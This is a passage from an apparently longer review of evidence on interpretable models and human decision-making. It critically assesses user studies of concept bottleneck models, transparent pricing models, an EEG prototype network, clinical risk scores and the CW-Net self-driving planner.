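The last two apartments tested whether people noticed the model's large errors. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this inflated price than people who could not. The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who could see the weights made larger errors on its price than people given a black-box model, and people with no model made the smallest errors.

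A second experiment, with prices cut to a tenth, gave much the same results. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before they knew there would be a model. The researchers then measured how far each person moved towards its advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.1 million and settles on $1 million gives the prediction a weight of 0.5. This weight did not differ significantly between the simple transparent model and the eight-input black box. This time, people who saw the model's coefficients were no worse at correcting its two large errors.

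Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the apartment. In the fourth experiment, they warned some participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Visible weights made no significant difference among people who saw the warning, but again kept the others closer to the wrong price.

In three of these four experiments, more transparency increased overreliance, or automation bias, whereas Borra and colleagues warn that limited transparency may increase it. But the participants were members of the public with little at stake, and the model was a single weighted sum. A doctor who knows the subject might notice an unusual case despite the extra numbers.

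The researchers designed the unusual apartments by reading the model's weights and seeing that it overvalued bathrooms. This supports the earlier argument that readable models help developers find faults. The participants could see the same weights but mostly did not use them to find faults.

### Emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments on concept bottleneck models, with 705 online participants. In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 judged which of two sparrow species appeared in a photograph. Each person classified ten items without learning whether the answers were right. The model was right on eight of the ten.

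The researchers divided participants into four groups. One had no help, one saw only the model's label, one saw the label and which of six concepts the model had detected, and one could also change those concepts and see the label update. The email concepts included time pressure and a request for a reply, and the sparrow concepts included a striped chest and a white throat. Because every group with help received the same labels, comparing the label-only group with the concept groups isolates the effect of transparency.

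The table shows each group's accuracy and whether it differed significantly from that of people without help. The p-value, corrected for multiple comparisons, is the probability of a difference at least that large if the help had no effect.

| Help | Emails | Better than no help? | Birds | Better than no help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | – | 73% | – |
| Label only | 81% | yes (p = 0.043) | 79% | not significant (p = 0.51) |
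| Label and concepts | 83% | yes (p < 0.001) | 82% | yes (p = 0.016) |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | yes (p = 0.002) | 83% | yes (p = 0.005) |

Neither concept group was significantly more accurate overall than the label-only group in either study. On birds, concepts improved accuracy significantly compared with no help, while the label alone did not, but this does not show that concepts help more than the label. The label-only and editable-concept groups differed by four percentage points (p = 0.64).

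The results are consistent with no benefit from seeing the concepts, but the study was also too small to rule out a useful benefit of several percentage points. An 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 79% to 83% would require about 1,500 decisions per group, even without correcting for multiple comparisons. Each bird group made about 850.

In the bird study, the researchers excluded 38% of participants, mostly for failing attention checks, and two-thirds of those who failed were in the group without help. The people left in that group may have been unusually attentive, which would make the measured benefit of help too small. To fill the groups, the researchers stopped assigning people entirely at random after the first 400. Restricting the analysis to those 400 did not change the results.

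### The people who never edited a concept

About a third of the participants who could edit concepts never did so (31 of 87 in the email study and 30 of 86 in the bird study). When Bogani and colleagues excluded these people from the bird results, the editable group's accuracy rose from 83% to 86%, significantly higher than the label-only group's 79% (p = 0.049). Their conclusion that concept models can improve on non-interpretable support in overall accuracy depends on this result.

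The comparison is no longer between randomly chosen groups. People who edit concepts may be more careful than people who don't, and careful people would probably do better with any kind of help. The label-only group also contained careless people, but nobody could identify and remove them because that group had no concepts to edit.

Differences in engagement could explain part of the seven-point advantage of editing. If the whole editable group scored 83% and those who edited scored 86%, the others must have scored about 77%. If the label-only group contained the same share of less engaged people, and they also scored nine points below the rest, its more engaged members would have scored about 82%. The advantage of editing would then shrink to four points, the same as the original difference between the full groups, which was not significant.

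Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that self-selection may explain part of the result, but they doubt that it explains all of it, because leaving out the same kind of people in the email study did not improve the results comparably. This is reasonable, but carelessness may do less harm with emails, which people read every day, than with unfamiliar sparrows.

On birds, participants were right in 88% of the cases where they edited at least one concept and 79% of the cases where they edited none. On emails, the figures were 82% with edits and 83% without. The association on birds remained among people who edited at least once, so it does not come entirely from differences between people who edit and those who don't. But participants chose which cases to edit, and they may have edited the photographs they examined most closely.

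Researchers could avoid the problem by requiring a randomly chosen group to check every concept and comparing its results with those of everyone in a group that saw only labels.

### Real corrections and simulated ones

In the bird study by Bogani and colleagues, people who could edit the model's concepts reached 83% accuracy, whereas a simulated expert would have reached 100%. The label predictor identified all 59 test birds when given the correct values of all six concepts, so all of the model's mistakes on those birds came from wrongly detected concepts.

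Most users left most wrong concepts alone. They changed 33% of the concepts that the model had detected wrongly in the bird study, and 22% in the email study. They also changed some that were right, 5% on birds and 9% on emails. Suppose one of an item's six concepts is wrong and the user keeps every change. The average effect is then

- birds: 0.33 errors removed and 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 added
- emails: 0.22 errors removed and 5 × 0.09 = 0.45 added

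The edits barely help on birds and make the concepts less accurate on emails. The email figure may make the edits look worse than they were, because the concepts are partly a matter of opinion and a user who changed a "correct" concept may have read the email differently. When two of the researchers labelled the emails, they agreed on only 74% of the concepts, compared with 90% for the birds.

The experiments were easier than real use in one respect. The researchers chose bird photographs in which every relevant body part was visible, and they checked the concept labels by hand. With ordinary photographs, people would more often be unable to check a concept.

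Showing wrong concepts may also lead people to reject correct advice. In Bogani and colleagues' bird study, when the model's label was right, each wrong concept reduced the odds of accepting the label by an estimated 28% among people who could see but not edit the concepts. There was no such drop among people who could edit them. The difference between the groups was just statistically significant, but neither group's trend was significant on its own, and the researchers describe the analysis as exploratory.

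Overall trust in the model did not differ significantly between the groups that had help, but people who had edited concepts were less inclined than the label-only group to agree that the system performed better than a human novice. The model was wrong on one item in five, so lower trust is not necessarily a bad result.

### Blackjack players and dermatologists

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested concept models with 104 lay people and 12 skin specialists. The lay people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack. The model detected concepts from the cards, such as the total value of the player's hand, and recommended a move.

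Half of the players had a model that was 98.9% accurate in tests. The other half had one that was 81.3% accurate, because the researchers had trained it on a deck with different designs for the aces and sevens. Within each half, one group of 13 saw only the recommended move and another also saw the concepts. The remaining groups could edit the concepts, and some also had saliency maps.

| Model | Recommendation only | Recommendation and concepts |
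|---|---|---|
| More accurate | 84.6% | 91.0% |
| Less accurate | 78.1% | 81.4% |

The percentages are the share of moves that matched a standard playing strategy. Furby and colleagues report that concepts improved accuracy significantly (p = 0.042). They used a one-sided test, which checks only for an improvement. A two-sided test, which also checks for a decline, would give about 0.084. The comparison isolates transparency, but with groups this small it is only weak evidence of a benefit.

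Editing the concepts did not significantly improve accuracy. People who made edits agreed with the model more often, and Furby and colleagues suspect that some came to trust it too much. But players with the more accurate model would have scored higher by following every recommendation, if the model was as accurate in the games as in the tests. Some may have preferred their own strategies to the model's recommendations.

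The experiment had no proper control group. Each person played the first game unaided and the next 14 with the model, so any improvement after the first game could have come from practice. Bogani and colleagues add that players had to edit yes-or-no concepts with sliders and may not have understood what a middle value meant.

The 12 specialists were doctors, consultants or trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each diagnosed ten photographs showing either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model used 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and classified 70% of the photographs correctly. All participants could see and edit the concepts, and half also had saliency maps.

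On average, the specialists were right 78.3% of the time, compared with 70% for the model. The experiment did not measure their accuracy without the model, so the model may have improved it, lowered it or made no difference. There was also no group that saw only the diagnosis. The experiment therefore cannot show the effect of the advice, the concepts or the ability to edit the concepts.

In the study by Furby and colleagues, seven of the 12 specialists edited concepts, making 93 edits in all, 14 of which changed the model's diagnosis. The edits generally made the concepts at least as accurate as before, but they did not make the model's diagnoses more accurate. The researchers conclude that the model gave weight to different concepts than the specialists did. In the simulated tests described earlier, correcting concepts usually raised accuracy, but those tests corrected many more concepts,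 and no doctor chose which ones.

The specialists agreed with the model's original diagnosis on 66% of the photographs for which they edited a concept, and on 82% of the others. Furby and colleagues think editing helped people judge how far to trust the model, because 66% is close to its accuracy of 70%. However, a doctor can agree with a model 70% of the time and still accept all its mistakes. It is also possible that the specialists edited concepts because they already disagreed with the diagnosis.

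### How many concepts people can check

Bogani and colleagues used six concepts, far fewer than the 112 in the standard bird model. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*, tested the effect of increasing the number of concepts. They asked 125 online participants to mark which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts were present in photographs of scenes, and then say which of four scene types the model would predict. One group saw example images instead of concepts.

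| Explanation | Present concepts recognised | Median time per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example images | – | 11.6 seconds |

With more concepts, people took longer over each photograph, but their time per concept fell from about 2.2 seconds with eight concepts to about 1.4 with 32. At that pace, checking all 112 bird attributes would take more than two and a half minutes, and people would probably miss many of them.

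When the researchers calculated the model's prediction from the concepts people marked, it was right about 64% of the time, regardless of the number of concepts. People's mistakes in recognising concepts often gave the wrong scene type the highest score. With example images, accuracy was 60% and people took less time.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked participants to choose between simpler explanations and ones that accounted for more of the model's predictions. Most (82%) chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. The researchers recommend using no more than 32. That is probably the most people will tolerate, but more than they can check reliably, since participants missed over a quarter of the concepts even with only eight.

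The participants had little knowledge of machine learning and no particular expertise in the images. A radiologist would recognise bone spurs more reliably than these people recognised objects in a room. The experiment also tested whether people could predict the model's output. The apartment experiments show that people can do this well without making better decisions. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) studied post-hoc explanations and found no evidence that the number of features affected people's ability to tell which model was more accurate.

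### Clinicians reading brain recordings

The largest improvement among professionals comes from *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2024). Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity, and intensive care units use it to detect seizures and similar patterns that can harm the brain. The researchers built a prototype network that compares a new recording with stored ones and assigns it to one of six classes.

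Eight clinicians classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with the model and once without. They included a nurse, an EEG technician and several doctors, none of them an EEG expert. The researchers decided at random who would have the model first. Average accuracy was 47% without the model and 71% with it, and all eight improved.

When clinicians had the model's help, they saw a similar stored recording and a bar chart of the model's predicted probabilities. They could have improved just by choosing the class with the tallest bar. The study shows that the system as a whole helped, but not whether its transparency contributed, because no group saw the chart without the recording.

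Duke University's press release, published by Medical Xpress (2024), says these clinicians also did better than people who had used a similar black box in a previous study. That comparison can't show whether the explanations helped, because different people took part in the two studies. The interpretable model was also significantly more accurate than the black box, so its users would probably have done better even if both systems had shown only a label.

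The higher accuracy supports the case for interpretable models, but the comparison was not entirely equal. The researchers started training their model from the black box's weights, so some of the improvement could have come from extra training that the black box did not receive.

The preprint, *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns* (2022), reports that the researchers invited 13 clinicians, of whom eight completed both stages. They took an average of 32 seconds per recording with the model and 25 without it. They also agreed with each other more often with the model, on 62% of recordings instead of 47%. People who follow the same advice will agree more even when the advice is wrong, so the higher agreement is not separate evidence that their judgement improved.

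The recordings were probably easier to classify than those in an ordinary ward, because the researchers selected ones on which experts largely agreed and represented the six classes equally. The stored example might be more useful for the many ambiguous recordings in an intensive care unit, because it gives a clinician something to compare them with. But Barnett and colleagues point out that the model does not show why it rates two recordings as similar. A clinician still has to work out whether the similarity matters.

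### Whether transparency reduces overreliance

Bogani and colleagues' results can be used to estimate the two rates in the earlier formula for team accuracy, which are the share of errors caught and the share of correct predictions overturned. The figures marked "about" are calculated from their rounded percentages, so the share of errors caught could be off by up to five percentage points and the share of correct predictions overturned by up to one.

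| Task and help | Model's errors caught | Correct predictions overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Emails, label only | 55% | about 13% |
| Emails, label and concepts | 68% | about 13% |
| Birds, label only | about 55% | 15% |
| Birds, label and concepts | about 50% | 10% |
| Birds, label and editable concepts | 60% | 11% |

On emails, people who saw the concepts followed the model's wrong label 32% of the time, compared with 45% for those who saw only the label. This is the best evidence that transparency can reduce overreliance, but it is fragile because the p-value was 0.047, the model's errors came from a set of only six emails, and the group that could edit concepts did not catch significantly more errors than the label-only group.

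Showing people the concepts seems to have reduced the harm from wrong advice without making them better at spotting fraud. On the emails the model got wrong, people who saw concepts did about as well as people with no help.

On birds, by contrast, people who saw concepts tended to accept more of the model's correct labels but did not catch significantly more of its errors. The subgroup who edited concepts caught 65% of the errors, though their only significant advantage over the label-only group was on birds that the model had identified correctly. Bogani and colleagues attribute the subgroup's higher accuracy mainly to resisting the model's errors, but their own tests do not support this.

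These benefits also depend on how often the model is wrong. Suppose a model were right on 95% of emails and people behaved as they did in the experiment. Catching 68% of its errors instead of 55% would prevent fewer than one mistake per 100 emails, while overturning 13% of its correct predictions would cause about 12. People might trust a more accurate model more, but overruling it too often would still be a greater risk to team accuracy than missing its errors.

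Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept models are most likely to help when the task is difficult for the user, the concepts are easy to recognise and the user engages with them. This is plausible, and the improvement in EEG reading among non-experts fits the first condition. But the email and bird studies differed in how familiar the task was, how clear the concepts were and whether they used text or pictures, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. The evidence for engagement comes from people who chose to edit.

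The apartment experiments suggest that hospitals using a readable model could ask doctors to record their own judgement before seeing the model's, and could have the software warn them when a patient is unusual. The harm from visible weights disappeared in experiments that used these measures, although only the warning was tested directly against a group without it. Researchers would still need to test both measures on doctors, with one group seeing the model's reasons and another seeing the same predictions without the reasons.

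## Case reports and field tests

Most evidence from working hospitals and vehicles comes from case reports, which describe what happened when people built, tested or used one system. These reports can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, but they rarely include a comparison group, so it is hard to tell what would have happened with a black-box model.

### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project in which American researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate method, which learned readable rules, produced the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of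 death. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Patients with asthma died less often in the records because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their risk below that of other pneumonia patients.

The pattern was real, but a hospital could not safely act on it. Suppose 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they receive intensive care, and 20% would die at home. A model trained on hospital records learns the 5%, because almost all the asthma patients in the records received intensive care. If the hospital then sent 1,000 such patients home as low-risk, 200 would die instead of 50. Testing the model on held-back records would not reveal the problem, because those patients had received intensive care too, and learning the pattern would make the model look more accurate.

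The neural network was trained on the same records, so it had probably learned the same pattern. But a network combines asthma with the other inputs in many units, and the effect of asthma can differ from patient to patient, so no single weight shows the pattern. Someone who already suspected the pattern could have switched the asthma input on and off and compared the predictions. The researchers were more worried about similar patterns that nobody suspected, and they decided not to use the network on patients.

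Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. The asthma effect appeared again, this time as a separate term that lowered the predicted risk. With pairwise terms, this readable model had an AUC of 0.86 on these data, slightly above the 0.85 of a random forest, which is a black box.

They suggest that experts delete or redraw such terms. Deleting the asthma term makes the model treat patients with asthma as if the condition made no difference, although they are at higher risk without intensive care. Redrawing the term upwards is closer to the truth, but experts can't tell from the records how far to raise it. A model retrained without the asthma column could learn the same effect from related inputs, as in the earlier example of the portable X-ray machine.

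The case proves that people can find a dangerous pattern by reading a model when accuracy tests miss it. How often they do so is unknown, because nobody knows how many harmful patterns readers have overlooked. Doctors recognised this one because they knew what asthma does to the lungs, and they might not have questioned a misleading curve for an unfamiliar blood test. By 2015 the researchers already knew about the asthma problem, so finding it again was easier than finding a new one would have been.

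The original discovery did not require using a readable model in patient care either. The rule-learning method exposed the fault in the data even though another method predicted better. A hospital could get some of the same benefit by training a readable model alongside a black box and having doctors inspect the readable one, but the black box might still have learned faults that the readable model had not.

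### A points score for seizures

Some interpretable models have gone into routine use, including 2HELPS2B, a points score for the risk of seizures in hospital patients. Many seizures in very ill patients cause no visible movement, so doctors need continuous EEG to detect them, but hospitals have too few machines and trained readers to monitor everyone for days.

Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017) developed the 2HELPS2B score in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, using 5,427 EEG recordings. The score's name is a memory aid for its six items.

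| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| A rhythmic or repeating pattern faster than two per second (2 hertz) | 1 |
| Occasional epileptiform discharges, such as isolated spikes | 1 |
| Certain repeating patterns on one side of the brain, or on both sides independently | 1 |
| "Plus" features, such as extra fast or sharp activity on top of a pattern | 1 |
| An earlier seizure | 1 |
| Brief bursts of rhythm that may be short seizures | 2 |

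The estimated risk is 1/(1 + e^(3 − score)), which gives about 5% for a score of 0, 12% for 1, 27% for 2 and 50% for 3. A patient who has had a seizure and whose EEG shows a pattern on one side that repeats slightly more than twice per second has a score of 3 and a risk of 50%. If another reader measured the same pattern as repeating slightly less than twice per second, the score would be 2 and the risk 27%.

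2HELPS2B therefore resembles a concept bottleneck model in which a person replaces the encoder. A trained reader decides whether each pattern is present, which avoids the problem of a network whose concept scores don't mean what their names suggest. But a hospital can use 2HELPS2B only where someone can read an EEG, and two readers may disagree.

Struck, Tabaeizadeh and colleagues (2020) tested the 2HELPS2B score on about 2,100 other patients in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score for Inpatient Seizure Risk Prediction*. The remaining risk of a seizure fell below 5% after one hour of monitoring for patients with a score of 0 and after 12 hours for those with a score of 1. Patients with higher scores needed at least 24 hours of monitoring to reach the same threshold.

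The developers have reported that hospitals using the score cut monitoring time per patient by more than half. This shows that the score changed practice and freed machines for other patients, but it is much weaker evidence about patients' health. Once a hospital disconnects a patient after an hour, it no longer records any silent seizures that follow, so the shorter monitoring will look safe in its own data. Among 1,000 patients with a remaining risk of just under 5%, nearly 50 could have a seizure that nobody sees. A trial would need to follow both these patients and the extra patients who get a machine to find out whether the second group benefits more than the first loses.

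Scores like this one remain common at the bedside largely for practical reasons. A doctor can learn the items, add them up without software, and explain the total to a colleague over the phone. A hospital can adopt a score from a journal article without buying a product or connecting one to its records system. These advantages help a score spread whether or not it improves decisions, so wide use is not evidence of safety.

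### A readable formula that doctors withdrew

Doctors have also withdrawn transparent models, sometimes long after the fault was visible. Laboratories use a short formula to estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood, based on age, sex and the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. A widely used version from 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black, because the kidneys of Black participants in the underlying studies had on average filtered better than their creatinine levels suggested. A formula from 1999 had a similar multiplier.

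A higher estimate indicates healthier kidneys. In the United States, patients generally start to collect waiting time for a transplant when their estimate falls to 20. The multiplier raised an estimate of 18 to 20.9 (18 × 1.159), so a patient with that estimate could not start collecting waiting time until the disease got worse.

Anyone could read the race multiplier in the published kidney formula. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, 2020) discusses it alongside similar adjustments in heart surgery, obstetrics and other fields. In 2021, more than 20 years after the first such multiplier appeared, American kidney specialists recommended a new formula without race.

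People may not correct a fault even when they can see it. Many doctors saw the multiplier and thought it scientifically justified. But because the formula was public, hospitals could later recalculate old estimates and identify the patients it had delayed. In 2023 the US transplant network began restoring their waiting time. If the model had been secret or unreadable, critics would have found it much harder to show which patients had lost time and how much.

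### Concepts inside a car's planner

The most detailed field test of a concept model took place in a car. Researchers at MIT and the self-driving company Motional built the system, CW-Net (concept-wrapper network), and published the study in *Nature* in September 2026. An earlier version of the paper, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024), explains how it works.

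In a self-driving car, perception software identifies the objects around the car, a planner chooses a path, and a controller follows it. Motional's planner was a neural network trained on 80 hours of expert human driving. It generated several possible paths and converted each combination of scene and path into a list of numbers. The last layer turned that list into a reward, which was higher the more the path resembled human driving. The planner chose the path with the highest reward.

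The researchers replaced this last layer with two new ones. The first scores each path on concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The second computes the reward from those scores alone. They left the rest of the network unchanged, trained the concept layer on labelled driving scenes, and trained the reward layer to choose the same paths as the original planner. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the final training set had 130 million examples.

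In simulated driving, CW-Net's results were within 1% of the original planner's on every measure, so adding the concept layer barely affected performance. But CW-Net had learned to copy the planner, including its faults. Momchil Tomov, an engineer at Motional and one of the study's two senior authors, says the planner was an earlier experimental version with notable gaps (Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*). This result therefore doesn't show how much accuracy the best available planner would lose with a concept layer.

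### Faithful explanations from inaccurate concepts

Kenny and colleagues call CW-Net's explanations "causally faithful" because the planner's choice depends only on the concept scores. As with any plain concept bottleneck model, this does not guarantee that each score measures the concept it is named after.

The 2024 version reports that the concept layer had an average precision of 23% and an average recall of 77% on new scenes. At those rates, if a concept were present in 50 of 1,000 scenes, the layer would detect it in about 39 of them and wrongly report it in about 129 of the other 950. Precision was 20% for "approaching stopped vehicle" and zero for the cyclist concept. Missing labels may explain part of the low precision, since a scene can fit a description that nobody attached to it. The *Nature* paper's supplementary results still show errors in recognising concepts, as noted in The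 Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*.

The planner drives almost exactly as well as before, which is surprising if the concepts are so often wrong. Leakage is the likely explanation. The design even requires the scores to carry some information about the path as well as the scene. An invented example shows this, with a reward of 2 × (approaching stopped vehicle) − 1 × (close to another vehicle).

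| Possible path | Approaching stopped vehicle | Close to another vehicle | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.72 | 0.35 | 1.09 |
| Drive on | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

The car brakes because that path has the higher reward. The same vehicles are on the road in both rows, so if the scores described only the surroundings, every path would get the same scores and the same reward, and the planner could not choose between them. Some difference in the scores is legitimate, because one path can bring the car closer to a vehicle than another. The rest comes from information about the path that isn't reflected in the concept's name.

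The car's dashboard displayed only the scores for the chosen path, in this case 72% and 35%. A driver could see that the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" was high, but would also need the other path's scores to learn why the car had rejected it.

### The traffic cone, the parked cars and the cyclist

The researchers tested CW-Net in a real Motional car on a closed course and a private lot. An experienced safety driver sat at the wheel, ready to take over, and a separate rule-based system could override the planner.

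The car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. The dashboard showed a peak in "approaching stopped vehicle" just before each stop, although there was no vehicle ahead. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place, with almost the same pattern of speeds and scores.

This test ruled out the cone as the cause, but it didn't establish Kenny and colleagues' interpretation that the planner had mistaken something for a stopped vehicle. The score's precision is 20%, so it may respond to many situations in which human drivers tend to slow down. A more direct test would set that score to zero in the recorded scene and check whether the planner still chose to stop. *ConceptTree* (2026) describes changing individual concepts in this way on a robot that handles objects, which fixed wrong decisions without retraining.

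In another episode, the car stopped before a pick-up and drop-off area. The driver blamed the area, but the score for "close to another vehicle" was high. When the driver moved the car away from some parked vehicles, the score fell and the car set off again. However, this test used a different version of CW-Net, in which the concept layer ran alongside the planner without determining its choice. The claim of causal faithfulness therefore does not apply to these scores, though they may still have been a useful clue. Kenny and colleagues also left out a fourth episode because the displayed concept had not caused the braking. That was right for a paper about faithful explanations, but it means that the published episodes include only cases in which the display helped.

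The cyclist episode is the most relevant to safety. The car stopped for a cyclist every time, so the driver had good reason to think it was working properly. But the score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver gradually became more cautious and began switching on self-driving mode at lower speeds. Later analysis showed that the perception software had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no inputs for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist. The backup system had stopped the car.

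A record of the car's movements alone would not have given the driver this warning, and the caution turned out to be justified. But the low score did not prove the fault, because the cyclist concept had a precision of zero in the earlier tests and was not a reliable detector in any situation. Even in a planner that did receive information about cyclists, leakage could let another concept's score carry that information, and the car might respond correctly while the "close to cyclist" score stayed low. A driver who saw a low score should slow down in either case, but an engineer would have to investigate further before deciding what to repair.

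The engineers could also have found this fault without CW-Net, by checking which kinds of object the planner received as inputs or by recording how often the backup system overruled it. A count of overruled paths would have been a more direct warning, because it shows that the planner has chosen a dangerous path, whatever the reason. The concept display had the advantage of pointing to the cyclist.

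It was the backup system that protected the cyclist in these tests, and a few successful stops are weak evidence of its reliability. If a system works in all of n independent trials, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence, so after 30 successful stops it could still fail about one time in ten.

### Whether the display helps other people

Kenny and colleagues also recreated the three episodes online for 120 people. Half saw CW-Net's explanation and half saw a generic one. They then rated how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief (for example, that the cone had caused the stop). Average agreement was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanation and 5.46 with the generic one, a large and statistically significant difference.

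The driver was wrong in all three episodes, so people did well if they believed the display. Because the concepts are often inaccurate, it matters just as much whether people reject a misleading explanation when the driver is right. An experiment would need both kinds of case to show that the display improves people's judgement as well as changing their minds.

The *Nature* version has different online studies. As The Rundown describes them, one involved nine experts from Motional and 30 other people. Another analysed data from 99 people who had passed attention checks, and compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. The explanations improved participants' predictions of what the car would do, including in surprising situations. This comparison is fairer than one with a generic message, because both groups received information about the car. But a person was driving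 when the researchers recorded the road scenes, and the participants watched on a screen without having to steer or brake in time.

The Rundown, citing the project's own page, reports that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities and that a display in an ordinary car would have to avoid distracting them. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 28 metres in the two seconds its driver might spend reading a dashboard. An engineer who studies the recording afterwards is not under this time pressure, and both MIT News and Tomov present fault-finding by engineers as one of the system's uses.

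CW-Net is still a proof of concept, tested in a few situations with one type of planner. Tomov suggests that regulators may eventually require technology like it. The study reports no data on crashes, near misses or how quickly drivers took over. To collect such data, Motional could have safety drivers test the same planner with the concept display randomly switched on or off for each drive, and compare how often the backup system had to step in before the driver did.
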